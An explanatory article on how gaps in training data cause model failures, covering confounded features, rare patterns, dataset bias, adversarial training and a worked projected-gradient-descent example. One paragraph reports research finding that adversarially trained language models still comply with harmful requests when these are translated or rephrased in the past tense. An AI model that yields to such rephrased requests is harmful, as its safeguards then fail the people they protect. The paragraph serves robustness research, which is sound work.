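# Gaps in training data and what adversarial inputs reveal about them

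## Training samples, data distributions and worst-case inputs

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A classifier, for instance, receives inputs together with their correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. No collection of examples covers everything, and a model can match every example in it while following a rule that the people who set the task would reject. Researchers often discover such rules through adversarial inputs, which a person or a program chooses because the model fails on them. Some researchers also train models on those inputs, and they disagree about whether this makes a model better, worse or no different on ordinary inputs, which are most of what it will receive.

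### One classifier, two rules

Suppose a company wants a classifier that detects dogs in photographs. It buys all its dog pictures from one agency, whose software saves every file with the same compression setting, and this leaves a faint, fine-grained pattern in the pixels. The pictures without dogs come from elsewhere and lack the pattern. The classifier could then fit the data equally well by answering "dog" whenever a picture contains a dog or whenever it contains the pattern.

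The training set is the finite sample of photographs and answers from which the model learns. It is drawn from a data distribution, which gives the probability that a particular process, here buying pictures from these suppliers, produces each input together with its correct answer. The textbook *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) points out that nobody sees this distribution directly, only samples from it. A feature is any function of the input that carries information about the correct answer, so the dog and the artefact are both features. They are confounded features, because they always occur together in the training set and the data cannot show which of them matters.

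A missing case is a kind of input that belongs to the intended task but rarely or never appears in the training set. Two are missing from the company's data: a dog without the artefact, and the artefact without a dog. Enough examples of either would make one rule fit the data better than the other. Missing cases can also cause errors without confounding. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π and makes errors outside that range because it has no data there.

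Developers usually shuffle the collected examples, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest, called the held-out test set. This check cannot expose the dog classifier's artefact rule, because the held-out photographs came from the same suppliers and the rule gets every one of them right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of the problem small enough to inspect. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels had all predicted the answer in training, so no test set with the same regularities could have shown which of the three the network was using.

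A good held-out score therefore supports claims only about future inputs from the same source. It also gives no basis for choosing among equally accurate models, so the choice is left to chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed. The resulting models performed equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses.

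Neural networks can use compression artefacts as a cue. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers alone, a simple classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone. For some encoders trained on captioned pictures, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The compression traces helped or hurt recognition of the object depending on whether they lined up with its label.

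In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a large-scale experiment very similar to the dog example. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then recompressed each training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a randomly chosen setting otherwise. As $p$ rose, the resulting networks did better on test images recompressed by class in the same way. They did worse on the original test images, although weak links between class and setting caused no noticeable drop. Whether a network appears to improve or deteriorate can therefore depend on which test images the researcher picks. Unaltered ImageNet also has a link of this kind, but it is faint compared with the extreme case of the company's perfect confounding, and a network trained on ImageNet still separates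 the classes decently.

### Three meanings of "the true distribution"

People who argue about gaps in data often say that a training set lacks features of "the true distribution". The phrase can refer to at least three distributions: the one the collection process samples from, the one the model's inputs come from in use, and the one the people who set the task have in mind. The debate is usually about the last, the intended distribution. The three differ in the dog example. The frequencies below are invented and assume that the company puts its classifier into a phone app.

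| Kind of photograph | Per 100 collected | Per 100 in use | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, with artefact | 50 | 5 | dog |
| Dog, no artefact | 0 | 35 | dog |
| No dog, with artefact | 0 | 5 | no dog |
| No dog, no artefact | 50 | 55 | no dog |

The training set has no gaps relative to the collection process. It matches its source, and a million more photographs from the same suppliers would not break the tie. It does have gaps relative to use, where 40 in every 100 photographs belong to kinds that the training set lacks, and the artefact rule gets all 40 wrong. The intended distribution can be wider still. If the company means "dog" to include a rare hairless breed that no user of the app owns, and the agency's pictures include no such dog, then that case is missing relative to the intention but not relative to use.

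The training set lacks photographs that contain a dog or the artefact but not both. The feature "contains a dog" is not itself missing under any of the three readings, since half the training photographs have it.

The last column of the table has answers but no frequencies, as is typical. People can usually say what the right answer to a given photograph is, but they seldom have a view on how often each kind of photograph ought to occur. "Average performance on the intended distribution" is therefore not a well-defined number until somebody chooses the frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues hold that for complex problems even the intended rule is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people turn to learning from examples.

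The first two meanings differ in a real medical case. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the collected pictures. It may even have carried information that the skin did not show, in which case the most accurate possible model for those pictures would have to use it. But nobody expects ink on the skin when the classifier is helping to make the diagnosis. The ink is therefore a defect in the data relative to the classifier's use, but not relative to the process that collected the pictures.

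Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject talk of a data-generating distribution for predictions about people. They argue that there is no true distribution to approximate, only populations that somebody has chosen. In one of their tests, models predicted the incomes of Americans in 2018 from census data. About a tenth of the predictions changed by at least 10% depending on whether the training data covered the previous year or the previous four, while overall accuracy hardly changed. They also prove a version of the standard learning guarantees for finite populations, which doesn't assume a true distribution. The practical point, which doesn't require accepting the whole argument, is to name the population whenever one says that something is missing from the data.

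Even the first meaning is less clear for large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that developers train these models on vast amounts of text in which similar or identical passages recur, and rarely publish that text. According to them, held-out test sets in the traditional sense hardly exist any more.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; training normally uses a smoother relative of it. The population risk is the expected loss over a data distribution $D$:

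$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Since nobody has $D$, training works on the empirical risk, the average loss over the $n$ examples in the training set:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the artefact rule has an empirical risk of 0. Its population risk is also 0 if $D$ is the collection process, and 0.4 if $D$ is what the app's users send.

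The robust versions replace each example's loss by the largest loss that an adversary could cause by altering the input. Let $S$ be the set of permitted changes and $\delta$ one such change. Then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big], \qquad \hat{R}_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

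If $S$ includes both adding and removing the artefact, the artefact rule fails on every photograph, so its robust risk is 1 under either distribution. A rule that detects dogs would still have a robust risk of 0. Robust risk therefore distinguishes the two rules, which no held-out photograph could do, and the company does not need to buy new photographs to measure it.

Adversarial training is the attempt to make the robust risk small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it what became the standard form, a minimum over parameters of a maximum over changes. On a training set it reads

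$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. In practice the two alternate. With the parameters fixed, a search looks for the permitted change to each photograph that raises the loss most. An ordinary training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs, each of which keeps its original answer. Because this step changes the model, the next round needs a new search.

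The result of adversarial training depends on the choice of $S$. When developers include a change in $S$, they assert that it does not alter the correct answer, which is information the training set did not contain. This information can allow the procedure to repair the dog classifier, but the repair can fail if $S$ leaves out the relevant change. If the agency had stamped a large visible logo on its pictures, a set $S$ of faint pixel changes would not include removing the logo, and adversarial training could leave the logo rule unchanged.

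The method is also commonly called "worst-case training", but the worst case covers only the permitted changes around each starting point. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that robustness in this sense is still an average over the data distribution. The starting points come from the same collection process as before, so the robust average omits whatever that process leaves out, unless a permitted change happens to reach it.

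In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error: a search that misses the worst change near a given example, and a training set that covers the distribution poorly. Language models that have gone through adversarial training and refuse elaborate machine-made attacks may still comply with a harmful request when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage. Such prompts are ordinary language that the training examples did not include, and they don't need to be optimised against a particular model.

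### Bounded and unrestricted inputs

In most research on images, $S$ contains only bounded perturbations, meaning changes below a fixed size, usually too small for a person to notice. A common choice lets every pixel change by at most some $\epsilon$, for example 8/255 of the brightness range. Researchers use bounded perturbations partly because a program can produce millions of examples without a human looking at them. A change that small should not turn a dog into something else, so the altered photograph keeps the original's correct answer.

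The size of a change in pixel values is a crude measure of how different an image looks to people. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change but is a large one by the usual measures. They prefer to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and to treat the attacker's constraints separately. Their scale of constraints ranges from allowing only undetectable changes, to allowing changes that preserve the content, to letting the attacker create an input from scratch.

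*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial input as any image $x$ that makes sense to a human judge and for which the model's answer $f(x)$ differs from the answer $o(x)$ the judge would give. It needs no starting photograph. A bounded adversarial input must also lie within $\epsilon$ of a test image that the model gets right and that has the same correct answer. Bounded adversarial inputs are therefore a subset of unrestricted ones, and a minority of them. For the dog classifier, an agency photograph with the artefact filtered out could be a bounded example. A user's snapshot of a wet dog behind a car window is an unrestricted one if the model gets it wrong.

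Usage of the term varies. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such images, criticizes this imprecision and limits the term to changes to an existing image that people do not notice and that cannot be described by a limit on how much the pixels change. The broad sense, which allows any valid input, is the useful one for questions about missing data.

When an adversarial image isn't made by altering an existing photograph, it has no original label to keep, so someone has to label it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, provided that every human judge agreed it plainly showed a bird or plainly showed a bicycle. The model could abstain when unsure, within limits, but a single confident mistake would count as a defeat. They chose this task because existing methods could already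 reach perfect accuracy on an ordinary held-out test set, leaving only the adversarial inputs of interest.

Attacks on language models are almost always unrestricted, meaning that the attacker can use any prompt. Rando and colleagues explain that this is because a harmful reply is a failure whatever prompt produced it. The right answer for an image classifier depends on the input, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't shown that the classifier makes mistakes. They add that even the bounded problem for images, where the attacker can make only limited changes, remains largely unsolved, though they call it a toy problem.

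In the dog example, the classifier fails on an altered photograph because its training set had no dogs without the artefact. Other adversarial failures could have a different cause. A faint pattern could predict the answer in every distribution anyone cares about and still be something an adversary can reverse, and the resulting failure would not mean that a case was missing from the training data. Training on the altered photographs should help the company's users, because the artefact rule gets 40% of their pictures wrong, but it cannot raise the held-out score, which is already 100%, and might lower it. Once someone has said which inputs are typical, does an adversarial failure show that data are missing, and does training on it help on those typical inputs?

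## What a finite training set leaves out

The dog classifier's training set had no pictures of dogs without the artefact because the company's suppliers didn't produce any. If the company had instead drawn its training photographs at random from the ones its users take, it would still have missed some rare kinds of dog, because it could collect only a limited number of pictures.

### Rare cases

Call any recognisable kind of input a pattern, such as one breed seen from one angle. If a pattern makes up a fraction $p$ of a data distribution, one random example misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent examples all miss it with probability

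$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 1,000 patterns each occur in 1 of every 50,000 inputs, each is absent from a training set of 50,000 examples with probability $(1-1/50{,}000)^{50{,}000}\approx 0.368$, so about 368 of them are absent. Those 368 make up 368/50,000 of all inputs, or 0.74%, so a model that fails on every one of them loses less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

Someone looking for failures finds them much more often than an ordinary user, who sends a photograph of a missing pattern about once in 136 tries. Someone who works through a list of the 1,000 rare patterns finds a missing one on more than a third of tries, and can then repeat the failure at will.

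A held-out test set from the same distribution would measure the size of this gap without showing where it is. Among 10,000 test photographs, about 74 would belong to patterns missing from the training set, which is enough for a fair estimate of the 0.74%. But those 74 would cover only about 67 different patterns, so around 300 of the 368 would not appear in the test set.

In practice nobody knows the frequencies, so statisticians estimate the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the sample. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) gives its expected value as the sum of $p(1-p)^n$ over all patterns. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, avoids the need for frequencies by dividing the number of patterns that occur exactly once by $n$. This works because a pattern occurs exactly once with probability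 $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and dividing by $n$ gives almost exactly the pattern's expected share of the missing mass. In the example, about 368 of the rare patterns occur once. If everything else is common, the estimate is about 368/50,000, which is correct.

A pattern adds most to the missing mass when its frequency is close to $1/n$. Much more common patterns almost certainly appear in the sample, and much rarer ones each add little. Doubling the training set to 100,000 would leave about 135 of the 1,000 patterns missing, and 500,000 examples would probably include them all, but patterns with a frequency of 1 in 500,000 would then be as likely to be missing as these were at 50,000. How fast the missing mass shrinks depends on how many such patterns there are. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any rate of decline, however slow, there is a distribution whose missing mass declines more slowly.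 The estimate of the missing mass can also fail, because no estimator is consistent for every distribution, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

Models often succeed on inputs they haven't seen, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) discuss the distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A model can learn the year a novel came out only from text that states it, but it can compare two decimals it has never seen because a general rule covers them.

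For arbitrary facts, the Good–Turing count does predict errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expect a language model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time after pretraining if 20% of the birthdays in its pretraining text appear exactly once. The result assumes the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, and it holds even if the text contains no errors.

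Uzunoglu and colleagues then looked at cases in between, where the data make an unseen answer plausible without settling it. They trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied how many facts appeared only once in the training data. Models trained with more of these facts produced more correct new answers on test items that postdated what the models could have known. A model has to extrapolate to cases missing from its training data, and whether it fails depends on how much those cases have in common with the ones it saw.

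### The long tail

Rare patterns made up 2% of inputs in the example, but their share of natural data may be far larger. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of distinct subpopulations, such as bird species photographed close up or in foliage, with a long tail of rare ones. He works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. By the Good–Turing rule, about 17% of future inputs will come from subpopulations with no training examples. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner still gets about 15% of inputs wrong, which is the error rate that guessing on that 17% would produce.

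Feldman mainly asks what a learner should do with a training example unlike any of the others. It might come from a subpopulation with a frequency near $1/n$, which will come up again, or it might be an outlier so rare that it won't. The learner can't tell which from a single example. In the case Feldman considers, ignoring all such examples would lower accuracy by about another 7 percentage points, so the learner does best to memorise them all, including outliers and even some mislabelled examples. He counts a label as memorised if a model gets it right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

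In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this in real image collections. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that including the image in training raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of images was removed at random.

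Feldman and Zhang also searched for pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably improved the answer on one test image. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had that much influence. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Those images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, much as in the example of the 368 missing patterns.

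Some of this effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. The strongest influences were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs from a single session, and a user's new photograph would seldom have such a close match in the training set. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and these were mostly between similar-looking images from different sets of photographs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) still calls it unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. Memorisation may also have benefits that Feldman's account leaves out. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features.

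### How the examples were collected

More data eventually fills a gap that is due to rarity, but not one that exists because the collection process never produces a pattern. In that case $p=0$, so the probability of missing the pattern, $(1-0)^n$, is 1 for every $n$. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't detect such gaps either. The dog company's photographs fall into two kinds with many examples each. No kind occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, even though 40 in every 100 photographs from its users belong to other kinds.

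To see such a gap, researchers need to compare data from at least two collection processes. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 photograph collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training data. Differences in purpose explain part of this, since some collections focused on city streets and others on single objects. But the classifier also achieved 61%, against 20% for guessing, on images cropped to show only cars from five collections. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another included many racing cars.

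These differences affected recognition. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find cars on each of six collections and scored them by average precision, which rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without. The average score was 53.4% on test images from the same collection and 27.5% on the other five. Each collection is used for testing equally often in both averages, so the drop isn't just due to some collections being harder. Torralba and Efros suggest that it also arises because collectors pick certain scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and labellers draw the line between categories differently. Another cause they suggest is that each collection contains only a small sample of everything that is *not* a car. When they added other collections' negative examples to the tests, performance for three popular collections fell by about 20%.

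Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the identification game with much larger collections that their makers had intended to be diverse. A modern network could tell which of three collections a new image came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It did no better than chance on new images, so the network needs a real difference between collections to tell them apart.

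Fine-grained traces of compression and other processing are unlikely to explain most of the result, even though image encoders pick them up easily. Liu and He tried to suppress such traces by blurring the images, adding noise or shrinking them, in both training and testing. Accuracy fell but stayed high, and was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. Some traces may survive this treatment, however. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) mentions uses of the same test in other fields, on licence plates and on 15 public collections of brain scans.

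Since a network can tell the three collections apart this well, at most one of them can match the "visual world". But the collections may differ only in proportions. If one has many pictures of products on white backgrounds and another has few, a network can often guess a picture's source even though both contain every kind of picture. The network's success is therefore good evidence that the collections are skewed, but weaker evidence that any particular kind of picture is missing.

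ObjectNet comes closer to showing which cases are missing. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomly set the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. ImageNet tends to show chairs upright, from a usual angle and in a usual room, while ObjectNet also includes chairs lying on their backs. On the 113 classes the two datasets share, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, even though its objects are mostly centred and unobstructed. Further training on some ObjectNet images helped only slightly.

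The networks in that comparison date from 2012 to 2018, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. It also depends on how often each pose appears in the test images. Barbu and colleagues made odd poses as common as ordinary ones, which is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a user whose images mostly show upright chairs would see a smaller drop.

A lower score on a new test set doesn't always mean the training set lacked something. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, and networks did clearly worse on it. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the drop to bias in how the new images were selected, rather than to the networks having adapted to peculiarities of the old test images. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by how often human annotators agreed that an image showed its label. With only a few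 annotators per image, some images score high partly by luck, and their true agreement is lower. The new test set therefore contained somewhat harder images than Recht's team intended.

### Features that occur together

A missing combination of features can cause errors even when each feature is common. A linear classifier with two inputs shows how. The first input is +2 when a photograph has the artefact and −2 when it doesn't, and the second is +1 when the photograph has a dog and −1 when it doesn't. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and labels the photograph "dog" if the total is positive. In the company's data, every dog photograph is (2, 1) and every other photograph is (−2, −1).

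Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With these data that direction is always proportional to (2, 1), so weights that start at zero grow in that ratio. Suppose training stops when they reach (2, 1). A second run starting from (−1, 2) takes exactly the same steps, because those weights also give a total of zero on every training photograph, and it ends at (1, 3).

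| Photograph | Inputs | Total with weights (2, 1) | Total with weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, with artefact | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| No dog, no artefact | (−2, −1) | −5 | −5 |
| Dog, no artefact | (−2, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| No dog, with artefact | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 |

The two classifiers give exactly the same outputs on every photograph the company has, but on the two kinds of photograph it lacks, the first is always wrong and the second is always right. This is a small example of what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, with the starting weights playing the role that the random seed plays in their work.

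The example also suggests why training so often produces the unwanted rule. Developers normally start from small random weights, so the result is usually close to the first classifier, in which the stronger signal gets the larger weight. Networks with many layers are more complicated but have a similar tendency. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery, who works on identifying animals in photographs, said that models learn whatever signals are easiest to pick up. In one of her examples, somebody has added a white pixel to each image in a set of handwritten 4s and 9s, in one place for the 4s and right beside it for the 9s. A model trained on these images classifies them by the position of the pixel instead of the shape of the digit.

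A model can come to rely on a link between two features even when the link is imperfect. Raccoons mostly come out at night, and Beery's models did much worse on daytime raccoons even though the training set contained some. In another of her cases, models that read X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture and adjusted their diagnoses to the diseases common there. People who write examples for text datasets leave similar cues in their wording.

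However, some unwanted features do not indicate a missing case. For example, non-robust features are faint but predictive patterns that an adversary can reverse.

A held-out test set from the same source cannot reveal a gap left by the collection process, because the examples missing from the training set are missing from the test set too. It cannot reveal the artefact rule for the same reason. A random split is even less informative when the examples come in clusters. Photographs from one wildlife camera share a background, an angle and a local population of animals, so splitting them at random puts very similar images in both sets. Beery and others compared test images from cameras in the training set with images from new cameras. The score, an average over species that accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, was about 16% lower on the new cameras.

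Researchers can sometimes detect confounding without a second source by removing the thing the model is supposed to recognise. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how Model and Shamir did this in 2015 with several older collections of object photographs. They cut a small, apparently blank piece of background out of each picture and classified the pictures using only those pieces. Any success above chance has to come from something other than the object. Somebody has to decide in advance which part of the picture should matter, and the check doesn't cover cases where the unwanted feature is part of the object.

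### What web-scale data can fix

There is a good argument that very large collections close most of these gaps. At a frequency of 1 in 50,000, a billion random images would include about 20,000 examples of each rare pattern. Images from thousands of sources would also include many dogs without any one agency's artefact. Some of Liu and He's results support the point about varied sources. They trained networks on each of six large collections and on an equal mixture of all six, keeping the total number of images the same. On average across the six test sets, training on the mixture gave better results than training on any one collection. Since the amount of data was fixed, the gain came from the variety of sources.

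It was not a complete fix, because on each of the six test sets, the network trained on data from the same collection still did best. Increasing size alone also has diminishing returns. Barbu and colleagues cite evidence that performance grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase gives roughly the same improvement.

A larger web collection does not necessarily come from a new collection process, either. Liu and He tested how accurately a network could tell three collections apart, using all 20 ways of choosing three from the six. Accuracy fell below 80% in only four cases, which are exactly the ones that include both DataComp and LAION, two collections of a billion or more images taken from the same archive of web pages. The lowest score was 62.8%, below the 66.7% that a network would get by always recognising the third collection and guessing between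 these two. So the two look much alike, as one would expect of samples from one source, and anything that people seldom photograph or post will be scarce in both.

There is less evidence about gaps in text data because, as Rando and colleagues noted, developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't count what occurs once or never. Kalai and colleagues' argument still applies to arbitrary facts however large the training set is, because a larger body of text also includes more people whose birthdays it mentions only once.

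Beery objects to relying on scale because the world keeps changing. A dataset that covered everything today would not be representative a month from now. She gives the example of a camera manufacturer changing its sensor. A dataset collected before the change, however large, would have no images from the new sensor.

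## How adversarial search finds cases the test set misses

Developers who have no data from a second source can still look for a model's gaps by choosing its inputs themselves. Some write the inputs by hand, such as sentences meant to fool a language model. Others use a program to search for inputs that make the model fail, which can find failures far too rare to appear in a test set of practical size.

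### Following the model's score

If a model fails on one input in a million, someone testing it on random inputs needs a million draws on average to see a failure, and about three million to be 95% sure of seeing one. Somebody also has to know the right answer to each input. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, are highly inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures and can make an agent look safer than it is.

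A search can be much faster than random sampling because a classifier normally gives each possible answer a score, and the score can show that a failure is getting closer. If a model fails only when 20 independent yes-or-no properties are all present, and each is present half the time, the failure occurs once in $2^{20}$ inputs, or about once in a million. If each property slightly lowers the score of the correct answer, a program can start from any input, switch one property at a time and keep every switch that lowers the score. It reaches the failure after trying at most 20 switches. But if the score stays the same until all 20 properties are present, it gives the program no guidance, and the search does no better than random draws.

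The search shows that a failure exists but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The failure in this example is still a one-in-a-million event after the program has found it.

### Projected gradient descent

With photographs, a program doesn't have to try changes one at a time. If it has access to the model's parameters, it can calculate the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall with a change in each pixel. Projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as arguably the most widely used attack of this kind, applies the gradient repeatedly:

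1. Start at the original image $x$, or at a random point close to it.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point, keeping the model's parameters and the correct answer fixed.
3. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
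5. Go back to step 2, usually for a set number of rounds.

If $x^t$ is the image after $t$ rounds, the next image is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only the direction of each slope, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ projects onto the images within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The method increases the loss here, despite its name, because the attacker wants a large loss. Adversarial training uses it to search for the inner maximum. The version in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) starts from a random point and also keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range.

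An invented classifier that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as input illustrates the steps. It outputs "dog" when the total $x_1x_2 + 0.2$ is positive. The original input is a dog at (0.3, 0.5), with a total of 0.35. Each number may change by at most $\epsilon = 0.6$, so $x_1$ must stay between −0.3 and 0.9, and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 1.1. The search starts at the original input and uses a step size $\alpha$ of 0.2.

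Lowering the total raises the loss, so the program moves each input against the total's slope, which is $x_2$ for the first input and $x_1$ for the second.

| Round | Slopes of the total | After the step | After projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.23 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.19 |
| 3 | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.11 |
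| 4 | (0.3, −0.3) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.3) | (−0.5, 0.7) | (−0.3, 0.7) | −0.01 |

After five rounds the total is negative and the classifier no longer answers "dog". The second input went down and then up, because its slope changed sign once the first input became negative. A single step of the full size, 0.6, would have led to (−0.3, −0.1), where the total is 0.23 and the answer is still right. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step like this. Projected gradient descent finds more failures partly because it recalculates the slopes each round.

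The search can still miss a failure. From a starting point of (0.7, 0.1), the same procedure ends in the opposite corner of the permitted region, at (0.9, −0.1), where the total is 0.11 and no small step lowers it. Attackers therefore often try several random starts. Mądry and colleagues argued that the method comes close to the strongest possible attack among those that use only gradients, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no failure exists. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change the attack tries, so it may be higher than the share the model would get right under every permitted change.

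### Unusual poses and altered objects

A search that makes only faint pixel changes stays close to existing photographs. To find missing cases, the search must make larger changes that are meaningful to people, such as turning an object upside down.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, including a school bus and a traffic light. Six numbers set an object's pose, three for position and three for rotation, and a graphics program turned each pose into a picture. The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet. To check that the pictures were realistic enough, they first showed the classifier the objects from angles common in ImageNet. It was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than on ImageNet's own photographs.

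They then chose poses at random. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of them. A driver would experience a different failure rate, because the test counted every rotation equally, including ones rarely seen on the road, such as an upside-down bus. The objects could also be far from the camera and appear small. But some failures were close to ordinary views. Turning an object about 8 degrees from a pose that the network recognised could change its answer. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs on the internet of objects in strange poses that the network misclassified.

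Failures were so common that random poses were enough to find them. A search guided by the slope of the loss helped with the harder task of making the network give one particular wrong answer. Alcorn and colleagues estimated the slope by nudging each pose parameter and measuring how the loss changed. This search produced the chosen answer in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. Random search did fairly well because a pose has so few parameters.

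Two other networks trained on ImageNet misclassified more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong. An object detector trained on a different dataset failed on 75.5% of those it could be expected to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that either the datasets lack these poses, because photographers seldom take pictures from such angles, or the networks are fragile even around familiar poses. The first explanation fits their finding that Inception-v3 did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

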